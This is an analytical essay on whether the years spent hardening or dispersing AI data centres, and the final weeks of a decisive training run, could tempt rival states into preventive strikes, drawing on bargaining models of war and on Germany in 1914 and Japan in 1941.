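# Windows of vulnerability while AI compute is being hardened or dispersed

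## What a window of vulnerability is, and the two that AI compute may open

Suppose that an enemy could disable a country's AI data centres today but will no longer be able to in three years. Strategists call those three years a window of vulnerability, a limited period in which one side's important assets are open to an attack that will later be much harder. Such a period may be especially dangerous because a rival that expects to lose its chance to attack may decide to act now, when it could have waited if it expected to have the same chance later.

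The question has some practical importance because there are now serious proposals to close the window. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a paper for the think tank RAND, describes a plan to deter war over AI by making the American AI industry more resilient. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people over a broad range of tasks.) The plan draws on the Cold War, when some strategic developments stabilized the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. Resilience may well have the same effect once it exists, but it takes years to build. During those years the industry is still vulnerable, and the rival knows that the vulnerability is going away.

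### Windows, and two kinds of strike

The best-known window of vulnerability is one that American hawks feared in the 1970s, when they thought Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy US missiles in their underground silos. According to *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024), a Soviet official's archive later showed that the missiles still lacked the necessary accuracy in 1991, when the Soviet Union fell apart. Such mistakes seem to be common. *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera's lecture notes for his MIT course, calls windows "common in perception, rare in reality". But governments act on what they believe, so even a mistaken belief in a window can start a war.

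For the attacker, the same period is a window of opportunity. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. China's window of vulnerability, and the United States' window of opportunity, lasted until China tested its first bomb in 1964.

A preventive strike is an attack a state makes now because it expects the balance to be worse later, though no enemy attack is imminent. Van Evera's examples include Israel's war against Egypt in 1956, when Egypt's forces were growing. He classifies Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as preemptive instead, because Israel struck in the belief that Egypt was about to attack.

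Writers on AI often say "preemptive" where they mean "preventive". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to superintelligence, speaks of "preemptive military intervention" against an American project, and Hendrycks and colleagues call a government AI compound vulnerable to "preemptive attack". Neither supposes that the target is about to attack. The attacker would be acting on a forecast of the balance of power, which makes the strike preventive. This holds even in the last days of an important training run, when the time pressure could feel much like Israel's in 1967, because the attacker would be responding to the imminent loss of its chance to strike.

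### What there is to attack, and how to protect it

Compute means the chips, power, cooling and networks that companies use to train and run AI systems. Most of the compute that matters for the strongest systems is in very large buildings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks them, counts a group of nearby buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, as one AI data centre if they share a hardware owner or operator and run chips specialised for AI. A frontier data centre is one of the largest of these. The largest now, Colossus 2, has chips equivalent to about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100, the processor that Epoch AI uses as its unit, and they draw 1,246 megawatts, enough electricity for a mid-sized city.

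Epoch AI's database covers 99 such sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database included 45% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The five largest sites account for about 28% of the power capacity of the 99. Smaller data centres are harder to find and could together hold a lot of compute. A rival would also care more about one particular developer's compute than about the world total. That developer's compute could be far more concentrated, but Epoch AI often cannot tell which company is using a given site or how much of it.

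A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Along the way, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the other state needed to resume the run. The chips are very expensive and hard to replace, but a checkpoint fits on a modest amount of storage and can be copied to another city the same day. If an attack destroys the data centre and a good checkpoint exists elsewhere, the owner loses the use of the chips and the time it takes to find others, but can then resume the run from the checkpoint instead of starting over.

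Two broad approaches make compute harder to disable. Hardening protects a site so that an attack does less damage, for example by burial, reinforcement or air defence. Dispersal spreads the compute over many sites so that a small number of attacks cannot disable it. The aim of both is survivable compute, meaning that enough would remain after an attack for the work to continue.

Hardening and dispersing data centres are both difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. They estimate that burial would make construction take three to five times as long and raise a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Chips that train one model must exchange data constantly, which gets harder with distance, and every extra site gives spies another place to get in. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that tight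 security against theft probably means extreme centralisation, which leaves a project more exposed to a single military attack.

### The buildout window

The buildout window runs from the decision to build survivable compute until enough of it is working. It closes gradually, because each protected site that comes into service reduces what an attack could achieve, and eventually the remaining unprotected sites are no longer worth attacking.

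How long this takes depends on how much computing capacity counts as enough, and that amount keeps growing. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's research overview, *AI data centers*. If an ordinary build takes two years, an underground one would take six to ten, based on the multiple of three to five that Hendrycks and colleagues give for burial. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a pace that gives tenfold growth in just under two years. Hendrycks and colleagues think that refitting an underground site would become prohibitively difficult at about that size of expansion. A bunker planned around today's largest cluster could therefore be badly undersized before it opened, if the trend holds that long, which it may not.

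A state could instead protect only enough compute to run the models it already has, or to keep training at a slower pace. The window would then close sooner, but the rival could still stop the state from competing to build the next model.

Construction on this scale is also hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks land clearing and roof construction in commercial satellite images, and a foreign intelligence service can presumably do better. The rival would therefore have a fair idea of how long its opportunity will last. Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence through threats of sabotage, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. They add that a project could be sabotaged throughout a long construction phase. They also think that even rumours of hardening could cause alarm, and they would like states to agree not to attempt it. Frelinger and Mueller recommend nearly the opposite, and the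 disagreement is partly about how dangerous the buildout window is.

### The training-run window

The training-run window is much shorter. It lasts for the final weeks of a decisive training run, meaning one that a rival believes will produce an AI system that gives its owner a lasting strategic advantage. The window closes when the model is finished and copied, because bombing the training site would then no longer eliminate the model.

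*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of recommendations for a US-led effort, advises Washington to prepare for a nuclear-armed adversary that becomes convinced the project is close to a decisive advantage and might threaten force, including nuclear strikes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay critical of deterrence by sabotage, gives another reason the end of the run could matter so much, which is that a side that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it would be able to prevent the attack altogether.

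Even after a model is finished, an attack on the remaining data centres could hurt its owner, who still needs chips to run the model and time to turn it into weapons, defences or anything else that changes the balance of power. But running a model is much easier to spread over many sites than training one, so the attacker's task has become harder, though not yet hopeless.

The larger difficulty is that the rival may not know when the window opens. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence on the other side's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack". A training run three weeks from its end is harder to identify than a half-built bunker, which is visible from orbit, because from outside it looks like a data centre using electricity. The rival would need to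 know that the run is under way, roughly when it will end, and that the result will be decisive. Even the developer may be unsure whether the result will be decisive until the model has been tested.

The two windows can overlap. If a state carries out a decisive training run in unprotected data centres while it is still building protected ones, the run's final weeks fall inside the buildout window, and its rival has two reasons to attack soon. Both windows largely close once the state has enough survivable compute for the run, because an attack would no longer stop the training.

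### Four conditions for a strike

A closing window does not give a government a reason to attack unless four things are true, or unless its leaders believe that they are:

1. The strike would work now.
2. The same strike would work much less well later.
3. The attacker fears what will come after the window has closed.
4. The attacker can bear the cost.

If any one of them fails, the case for striking in haste fails too. For example, a hostile and frightened government may still have good reason to wait if it could do the same damage in five years.

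Whether a strike works depends on whether the aim is to delay a rival's AI programme or to end it. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, which showed that a state can hit such buildings and may choose to. Stopping a rival's programme is harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that China and the United States could strike each other's data centres but says that eliminating the programme might not be feasible. Hendrycks and colleagues write of the "relative ease" of sabotage. Both may be right, because an attack can delay a programme for a year or two without ending it. Whether the delay is worth having depends on what the attacker could do with the time.

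The second condition depends on the attacker's weapons as well as the defender's hardening. Von Hippel describes how American missiles became accurate enough by about 1990 to threaten Soviet and Chinese silos, and how Moscow and Beijing then put many of their missiles on mobile launchers. A window that one side has closed can open again when the other side's weapons improve. An attacker that expects this has less reason to strike before the window closes.

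How much leaders fear what comes later depends on what they believe about AI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the AI policy institute IAPS, lists as its first premise that China would have to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed artificial superintelligence. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI, Burdette and Demelash write that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. Many leaders may not hold these beliefs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they lack concrete evidence, which would make preventive war less likely.

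The frightened party may also be the one that is ahead. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged war unlikely in absolute terms, but thought an attack relatively more likely to be used to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They kept both findings in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. On that view, a leading state might strike a follower's data centres just before the follower caught up.

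Between China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, the hardest condition to meet seems to be that the attacker finds the risk acceptable. Both have nuclear weapons, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that would look harmless from outside. But it notes that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A government might do so again if it saw that its rival's leading AI systems were rapidly improving themselves and believed this would give the rival a decisive advantage.

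## Why a closing window can make a strike look rational

A government that fears its rival's data centres and has the means to destroy them may still do better by making a deal. War destroys things that both sides value. Whatever division of power and wealth they reach by fighting, they could have agreed on it beforehand and avoided those losses. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as the central puzzle about war. He argues that most explanations, including the usual account of preventive war, give reasons why fighting might look attractive but don't explain what stopped the two sides from finding a settlement that both would prefer.

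Fearon thinks rational leaders can fail to settle for two main reasons. One is that each side may have private information about its strength or resolve, and an incentive to bluff about it. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides would accept a deal if it were sure to last, but one of them will have good reason to break it later. A closing window creates a commitment problem, so it can lead to war even if nobody is bluffing or mistaken about the balance of power.

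### The promise a rising state cannot make

In Fearon's model, two states repeatedly divide something valuable while one of them grows stronger. In each period, the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war decides the division from then on. For AI compute, the rising state is the one finishing its bunkers or its AI model, and the declining state is the rival losing its power to interfere.

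As a made-up example, suppose that each year's benefits are worth 1 and that both states value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, so all benefits from this year on are worth 10 in total. A war does damage worth 1 to each side. The declining state has a 0.7 probability of winning a war today but only 0.3 from next year on.

If the declining state fights today, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, and the rising state can expect 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. The war would waste the other 2, so both would be better off with a peaceful split. For example, the declining state could take 70% of the benefits every year, worth 7 in total, and leave 3 for the rising state.

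This split would not last past the first year. From next year, the declining state could expect only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 from a war. The rising state could then cut the declining state's share to 20% a year, just enough to make fighting pointless, and the declining state would have to accept. Both states can foresee this. Even if the rising state gives up everything this year, the declining state can expect only 1 now plus 90% of 2 later, or 2.8 in total. It therefore fights now, because it can expect 6 from a war this year.

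Fearon's general condition for this outcome is

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, and p₂ is its chance from the next period on. c_B is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight both states give to the next period relative to this one. In the example, δ is 0.9, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.01, so the condition holds easily.

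Fearon argues that a declining state can fear the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to have a great deal of leverage over the United States, though it would not have invaded. A government that expects its rival to have far better AI could be in a similar position. A promise never to attack would do little to reassure it, because it would still worry about the terms it would have to accept on trade, territory and other issues.

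The declining state could in principle preserve its bargaining position by promising to fight next year if the rising state raises its demands, but this promise is not believable either, because the declining state would rather give in when the time came. A more promising option is for the rising state to give away some of the source of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains, which reduced the incentive to attack them. An AI leader could similarly hand over chips or share a model. A model is easy to copy, but the recipient might struggle to tell whether it had been given the best one.

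### How large the shift has to be

A small shift in power should not cause a war, because the rising state can compensate its rival for a small loss. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift must be. He asks for the most that the rising state could believably offer. It can give up all of this period's benefits. From the next period on, it can promise only what is left after it has taken as much as it could win by force, since nobody would believe that it would settle for less. If the total is below what the declining state can get by fighting now, no peaceful deal will hold. Rearranged, this becomes

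δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

- t is the present period, and t+1 is the next one.
- M₁(t) is what the rising state can secure for itself by fighting now, and M₁(t+1) is what it could secure by fighting in the next period.
- M₂(t) is what the declining state can secure by fighting now.
- B is the present value of everything there is to divide, now and in the future.
- δ is again the weight given to the next period.

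The left side measures the shift in power. The right side is the saving from peace, which is the total to be divided minus what the two states could get by fighting. War follows when the shift is larger than the saving. In the example, the shift is 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4 and the saving is 10 − (2 + 6) = 2, so there is war.

If each side loses 2 in a war instead of 1, the shift is 3.5 and peace saves 4. The rising state can now believably offer up to 5.5, more than the 5 its rival would get by fighting. A deal is therefore possible, but in Fearon's version the declining state would still fight, because the rising state sets the terms every year and keeps everything that peace saves. Powell's inequality identifies the cases in which no deal would hold, whoever makes the offers.

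Powell also gives a simpler version for states that care about the future nearly as much as the present. The declining state fights if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the benefits that a war destroys. If a war would destroy a tenth of the benefits, an increase of 12 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy a quarter, the increase must be more than 33 points, and if it would destroy half, no increase is large enough.

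A strike can look rational on paper even though a nuclear war could destroy almost everything, because d is an average over all the ways the conflict could go. Leaders who saw a one-in-ten chance that a strike on data centres would end in total destruction would put d at a tenth or a little more, and a moderate shift in power could then be enough to justify the strike. The simple model treats a one-in-ten chance of annihilation as no worse than the certain loss of a tenth of the benefits, but most leaders would probably demand much better odds. The model also assumes that the winner of a war takes everything, whereas a raid on data centres might only delay the loser.

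Speed matters as much as size, because the inequality compares one period with the next. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning increases from 0.3 to 0.7 over eight years, at five percentage points a year. With the original costs, the shift in the first year is only 0.9 × 2.5 − 2 = 0.25, far below the 2 that peace saves, and the shifts in later years are also below 2. Powell finds something similar when states bargain over land that is itself a source of military strength. They can trade small pieces peacefully if each piece changes the balance slightly, but handing over a mountain pass that changes it all at once may lead to war if the change is large enough. By this reasoning, a buildout window that closes one site at a time should be less dangerous than a training run that changes the balance of power on the day it finishes.

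Powell argues that war is not inevitable even when the prize cannot be divided, as may be true of a decisive AI system that only one side can have first. If a war would give each side some chance of winning the prize, both would do better to draw lots with the same chances instead of fighting. But they lack a way to make the loser accept the result, and a treaty on who may build such a system would face the same difficulty.

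A better reason to doubt that the condition often holds is that it seems to require a very large shift in power, as Powell concedes in a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. A state that is falling behind can usually make up some of the difference by spending more on its forces. A rival in AI could likewise build more compute or better weapons. That would not help much if its leaders believed that the first powerful system would improve too fast for anyone to catch up.

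### Haste and mistrust

Fearon and Powell explain how war can happen between states that calculate well. Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), focuses more on how governments behave under pressure. He hypothesizes that war is more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply, and he gives three reasons. A declining state that expects a war eventually may prefer to fight now. It may also rush its diplomacy, trying to settle disputes while it is still strong, and make mistakes that lead to war. Or it may give up on diplomacy because it expects the other side to break any agreement once it is stronger, leaving disputes unresolved until one leads to war.

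The loss of faith in agreements is Fearon's commitment problem seen from the diplomats' side. Rushed diplomacy is a separate danger, which can arise even if nobody wants a war. A government that thought it had three weeks before a rival's training run finished might issue an ultimatum it would have drafted more carefully if it had three years. The other side might not have time to work out whether the threat was serious.

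Van Evera also explains why remedies for one kind of attack may not work for another. When both sides gain by striking first, better warning of an attack makes both safer. But it does not remove the incentive created by an impending shift in power, when the declining state wants war soon and the rising state wants to avoid it. A hotline or an agreement to notify each other of military exercises could therefore prevent a panicked exchange over data centres but still leave the rival with its original reason to strike.

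He counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably grew out of windows, real or imagined. But a list of wars cannot show how often windows lead to war, because it leaves out the windows that closed peacefully. Lebow's *Windows of Opportunity* (1984) is subtitled "Do states jump through them?" Answering that question requires studying governments that passed up a chance to strike as well as those that took one.

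The United States let at least two such chances pass. It considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not. A decade earlier, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wondered in a letter to his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require the United States "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". Powell quotes the letter to show that peace has costs too. Eisenhower apparently thought that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but feared that paying to do so forever would drive the country to war or dictatorship. In AI, the expense of an endless race could likewise reduce the savings from peace and make a strike more tempting.

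Even when a window contributes to a war, it is hard to say how much. Fearon doubts that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause the war of 1914, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk one. Van Evera would not see this as much of an objection, because he thinks wars almost never have a single cause and a cause can matter without being necessary or sufficient. Their positions are compatible, since a closing window may do little between states that have no serious quarrel but may turn an existing crisis into a war.

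### When the shift in power is a choice

Standard models of preventive war take the shift in power as given, as if it came from one economy growing faster than another. They also predict that a rising state will keep the peace, because it gains by waiting. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that weak and rising states sometimes go to war, citing Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

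In other joint work, the political scientists Debs and Monteiro dropped the assumption that power shifts just happen. Large and rapid shifts mostly come from military investments, which a government can choose whether to make. If a rival can see the investment, it can threaten to strike before the investment pays off. A credible threat will deter the government from investing, so there is neither a shift nor a war. If the rival cannot see the investment, the government may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result when it is too late to stop. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective such attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that was not building anything. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

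The two windows for AI compute differ in how easily a rival can judge them from outside. A rival that sees a bunker being built can object early, and a government that took the threat of a strike seriously might never start building. A training run is harder to judge, so a government that could not risk waiting for the result might attack a run that would have produced nothing special.

### Strike now or wait a year: an illustrative example

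Waiting has value because a government may learn that the threat was never real. The example below compares that value with the loss of a chance to strike, using invented numbers in arbitrary units.

Suppose that a state is considering a strike on a rival's AI project. The state thinks the project has a 0.3 chance of being decisive, in which case the state would lose 100. A strike would stop the project with probability 0.8 but would bring its own loss of 20, including the expected damage from retaliation. Striking now prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 × 0.8 = 24, so the expected net gain is 24 − 20 = 4.

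The state can instead wait a year. By then it will have learned whether the chance of a decisive result is 0.6 or 0, which it now considers equally likely. If the chance is 0, it does not strike and avoids the 20 it would lose by striking. If the chance is 0.6 and a strike is still as effective, a strike prevents an expected loss of 0.6 × 100 × 0.8 = 48. Waiting is worth 0.5 × (48 − 20) = 14, well above the 4 from striking now, so the state waits.

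Now suppose the rival is hardening its data centres, so that in a year a strike will work with probability 0.4. In the bad case, a strike would then prevent an expected loss of only 24, so waiting is worth 0.5 × (24 − 20) = 2. Striking now is still worth 4, so the state strikes now, even though there is a 70% chance that the project would never have been decisive.

With a cost of 30, striking now is worth 24 − 30 = −6. If effectiveness stays the same, waiting is worth 0.5 × (48 − 30) = 9. If effectiveness falls, a strike next year would also be worth −6 in the bad case, so the state does not strike now or next year.

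| Cost of a strike | Chance that a strike works in a year | Value of striking now | Value of waiting | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 4 | 14 | Waits, then strikes if the news is bad |
| 20 | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | Strikes now |
| 30 | 0.8 | −6 | 9 | Waits, then strikes if the news is bad |
| 30 | 0.4 | −6 | 0 | Never strikes |

A closing window brings a strike forward only when the cost of striking is below 24 in this example. Without hardening, there is an even chance of a strike next year. Hardening turns that into a certain strike today if the cost is 20, but into no strike if the cost is 30. Hardening could therefore be dangerous against a rival that expects little retaliation and helpful against one that expects a lot.

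The window also has to close fairly sharply. At a cost of 20, the state would still wait if the chance of success fell from 0.8 to 0.5, because waiting would be worth 5. It would strike now only if it expected next year's chance to be below about 0.47. That threshold depends on how much the state can learn by waiting. If it expected to learn nothing, it would have no reason to wait, and any fall in effectiveness would favour striking now.

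The example also assumes that the rival does not finish within the year. If it might, waiting is worth less because the state could lose its opportunity to strike. With steady effectiveness and a cost of 20, the state would still wait unless it put the chance of the rival finishing within the year above about 71%, assuming this chance does not depend on whether the project is decisive. In the last weeks of a training run, the chance would be close to 100%, so the state would have to decide without the information that makes waiting worthwhile.

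The remaining assumptions are that the state cares only about average outcomes, weighs a loss next year the same as a loss today, can strike only once, would suffer the same harm from striking at either date, and has no deal on offer. We also assume that a successful strike ends the danger permanently. This may be the hardest assumption to accept, since a rival that keeps its engineers and a copy of its model can rebuild. If a successful strike only halved the eventual loss, striking now would be worth 12 − 20 = −8, and the state would not strike even though the window was closing.

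## Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941: wars begun before a rival's build-up was finished

In July 1914 Russia approved a four-year plan to enlarge its army. In December 1941 the United States was in the second year of the largest naval building programme any country had attempted. Germany and Japan knew about these programmes and roughly when they would be complete, and each went to war while it thought it still had a chance. These are the strongest historical cases for the claim that a visible build-up with a known end date invites attack, although each attacker also had another reason to hurry.

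### Russia's programme and the German war plan

Russia lost a war to Japan in 1904–05, and for some years afterwards its army was too weak to threaten central Europe. After 1909 good harvests brought in more revenue, and the government spent much of it on rearmament. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, thinks the arms race on land probably began with a 1910 reorganisation of the Russian army, which let it reach wartime strength faster.

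In December 1913 Russia and France concluded a railway agreement that would let Russia move its troops to the front up to 30% faster by 1917–18. On 7 July 1914, nine days after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the Russian legislature gave final approval to what became known as the Great Programme, which would expand the army and its artillery over four years. Historians usually put the planned increase in the peacetime army at about 40%.

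The Schlieffen Plan, Germany's plan for a war on two fronts, depended on speed. Germany intended to send most of its army west through Belgium, defeat France, and then turn on Russia. According to the popular history site Mental Floss, Schlieffen assumed that Russia would need six weeks to attack, but the Russians later committed to attacking about two weeks after mobilisation began. An earlier Russian attack would leave Germany less time to defeat France. Belgium was also strengthening the garrisons at Liège and Namur, fortresses that Germany had to capture quickly.

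The political scientist Lee traces Germany's motive for preventive war partly to this plan. If that is right, the size of the window depended on German strategy as well as Russian strength. Faster Russian trains would have threatened Germany less if it had planned to stay on the defensive.

By contrast, 1914 looked like a good year to fight. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, told the chancellor in March that Germany had largely completed its 1913 army expansion. France had just called up two new groups of conscripts at once, so two-thirds of its soldiers were inexperienced. It was also short of heavy artillery, but its reforms would take effect by 1916. Germany would struggle to pay for another expansion. It was already running a deficit, and it had funded the last expansion with a one-off wealth tax that needed Socialist votes.

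### What German leaders said about the timing

During the crisis that followed the assassination, Moltke said that "we shall never hit it again so well as we do now", because France and Russia had not finished enlarging their armies. He was following the Russian plans closely. Stevenson cites a General Staff paper of 4 July on Russia's growing power and a letter from Moltke to the chancellor a week later. The historian Lambi writes that the army saw the crisis as its chance for the preventive war it had advocated since 1912, and that the War Ministry seemed to agree on the timing.

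The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, made similar remarks. Van Evera quotes him as saying that if war had to come, it was "better now than in one or two years' time". In early 1918 he conceded that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", and recalled the generals' claim that "today war is still possible without defeat, but not in two years". His earlier remarks are better evidence, because by 1918 he was out of office and had good reason to share the blame with the generals.

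General Janushkevich, the chief of the Russian General Staff, later said that Russian leaders had believed Germany was longing for war because Russia's programme would not be complete until 1917. They therefore thought war was inevitable and that delay in mobilising might bring disaster. This is also a recollection, but it suggests that the completion date shaped decisions on both sides. Germany had a reason to fight early, and Russia therefore had reason to expect an attack and mobilise quickly, which in turn alarmed the Germans.

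### How much the window explains

Historians disagree more about how much weight to give such statements by German leaders than about whether they were made. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had used the July crisis to make a bid for world power. His account partly supports the preventive explanation, because it describes generals pressing for war before Russia was ready, but he thought Germany's aim was expansion more than safety. Dale Copeland goes further in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), arguing that Germany deliberately brought on a major war because it feared Russia's long-term rise.

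Van Evera argues more narrowly that the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, thought the window was too small to justify choosing a war against Russia, France and Britain, but large enough to justify risking one to crush Serbia. Some Germans also treated the crisis as a test, reasoning that if Russia was willing to fight over Serbia now, it would surely have fought later, when it was stronger.

Other historians put more weight on alliances and mistakes. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads responsibility across Europe's governments and stresses how poorly their leaders understood the likely consequences of their actions. Austria-Hungary wanted a war with Serbia but could risk one only with German backing, which it got. Russia supported Serbia and was itself supported by France.

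The Russians began preparing to mobilise on 24–25 July without realising that German mobilisation would mean immediate war. The German plan called for an attack on Liège on the third day of mobilisation, and the generals had kept this secret even from the head of the navy. On 29–30 July Bethmann Hollweg and the Kaiser belatedly tried to restrain Austria, but they gave up after the army reported further Russian preparations.

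This looks more like a gamble that escalated out of control than a planned war. Copeland's answer is that the late peace moves were meant to make Russia look like the aggressor. The disagreement is hard to settle because much of the evidence fits both accounts.

Two facts suggest that the window was not the main reason Germany went to war. The German army had wanted a preventive war since 1912, when Russia was already recovering, yet the government did not start one during the Balkan crisis of 1912–13. By early 1913 European armies had nearly three-quarters of a million more men under arms than was normal in peacetime, and the crisis still passed without a general war. The government acted on the army's argument only in a second crisis, when an ally asked for support.

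Rearmament had also made Russia bolder. In 1909 it had accepted Austria's annexation of Bosnia largely because its forces were in no condition to fight. In July 1914 its war and navy ministers supported a firm line. Russia's leaders already felt strong enough not to back down again, although by the standard theory they should have waited until 1917, when Russia would have been stronger still.

Stevenson concludes that the arms race and the shift in the military balance were necessary for the war and critical to its timing, but far from sufficient to explain it. This seems the most defensible position. He also compares 1914 with two earlier arms races. In 1870 Moltke's uncle, who then led the Prussian staff, also preferred to fight before France could rearm, although Stevenson finds that Prussia's advantage was not yet shrinking. An arms race between 1887 and 1893 began much like the other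 two but ended in a fairly stable balance, with both sides better armed.

### The American fleet that Japan could not match

Japan began a large naval build-up in secret in 1937, and the United States responded in earnest only after Germany overran France in 1940. That July, Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorized an increase of about 70% in the navy's combat tonnage. Japan was only part of the reason. Planners had to consider that Germany might conquer Britain and that the Royal Navy would then have lost its home bases, according to the US Navy's wartime account, reproduced in GG Archives' *The Wartime Navy*. EBSCO's *United States Begins Building a Two-Ocean Navy* describes a growing recognition that Germany and Japan were threatening American interests at the same time. A state that is arming largely against one rival can therefore open a window of vulnerability to another.

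The new ships would take years to arrive. In the meantime, the United States moved a quarter of its fleet to the Atlantic in the spring of 1941, which left Japan briefly superior in the Pacific. The Japanese navy tried to estimate how long its advantage would last. *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, one of the histories that former Japanese officers prepared for the US Army after the war, gives the navy's figures for the end of 1941. The United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships under construction or planned, and Japan had less than 320,000.

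| Year | Japanese fleet as a share of the US fleet | Planes Japan's navy expected to get | Planes it expected the US to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | About 70% | – | – |
| 1942 | – | 4,000 | 47,900 |
| 1943 | About 50% | 8,000 | 85,000 |
| 1944 | 30% or less | 12,000 | More than 100,000 |

The fleet shares for 1943 and 1944 were the navy's most optimistic estimates. The aircraft figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because only the American totals include army planes. Even so, Japan's planners expected to go from near parity to hopeless inferiority in about three years, and Japan could not build fast enough to prevent it. They estimated that American shipbuilding capacity was more than three times Japan's and could reach five or six times.

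In early September 1941 Admiral Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told his colleagues that Japan had a chance of winning a war now, but that "we are getting weaker". On 1 November the navy minister, Shimada, said that the navy stood a very good chance in the opening battles but could not be confident of victory if the war went into a third year. Three days later Nagano told a council attended by the emperor that Japan had no sure way to force the United States and Britain to submit, and that nobody could predict the outcome several years ahead.

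### The oil embargo and the shorter deadline

Japan's leaders went to war partly because they thought waiting would be worse. In July 1941, after Japanese forces moved into southern Indochina, the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japan had at most two years' supply in stock, and its navy could not fight without it. Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister in October, warned that "two years from now we will have no petroleum for military use" and feared that Japan would become a third-class power if it "just sat tight".

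The embargo left Japan much less time than the American shipbuilding programme did. The Japanese government had known about the new ships for a year without deciding to fight the United States, but within about six weeks of the embargo it had set a deadline of 10 October for deciding on war. The leaders missed that deadline, but in November they agreed to stop negotiating at midnight on the 30th and to attack in early December. Japan also wanted to move south in winter, when the Soviet Union would find it hard to attack in the north.

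On the fleet figures alone, Japan might have waited into 1942, since the steepest decline was still ahead. Van Evera argues that if Japan had held off until the spring, the war might never have happened, because Japan's plans depended on a German victory, which by then looked much less likely.

But Japan's refusal to make the concessions that might have ended the embargo probably owed more to the American naval build-up than to the embargo itself. The United States could have restored the oil as part of a settlement, but it was not going to scrap its new fleet. Tojo feared that the Americans would use an agreement to gain time and attack once they were stronger. This was a nearly pure case of the commitment problem, because any promise the United States made in 1941 would still have to bind it in 1944, when it would be far more powerful.

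The army's case for haste also did not rest on oil. On 5 November its chief of staff, General Sugiyama, gave four reasons why each day of delay would hurt:

- Japan could not keep up with the United States in an arms race, especially in aircraft.
- American defences in the Philippines were improving quickly.
- The United States, Britain, the Netherlands and China were coordinating their defences.
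- By spring, Japan might have to fight in the north as well as the south.

The American build-up made a deal look unreliable, and the embargo left Japan worse off the longer it put off choosing between a deal and a war. If the Americans had built the same fleet but kept selling oil, Japan would have had more time to negotiate and to see how Germany fared. If they had imposed the embargo without the build-up, Japan would still have been tempted to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, but it would have found a settlement easier to trust.

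Haste also made the decision worse. In late October Sugiyama objected that the leaders could not spare "four or five days" for further study. A week later two ministers asked for one more day to think, and Tojo insisted on a decision within two days even if they had to meet all night. Van Evera finds that the leaders' regular conferences apparently never examined Japan's chances of winning in any depth. Shimada and Nagano had both raised serious doubts about a long war, but nobody took the time to follow them through.

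Some American officials had wanted to postpone a conflict until their own forces were stronger. The embargo undermined that aim by giving Japan a reason to act before the new ships arrived. A government hardening its data centres could make a similar mistake if it also cut off a rival's supply of chips. The pressure on the rival to act would probably build more slowly than it did on Japan, because installed chips keep working for years, while Japan's navy was using up its oil.

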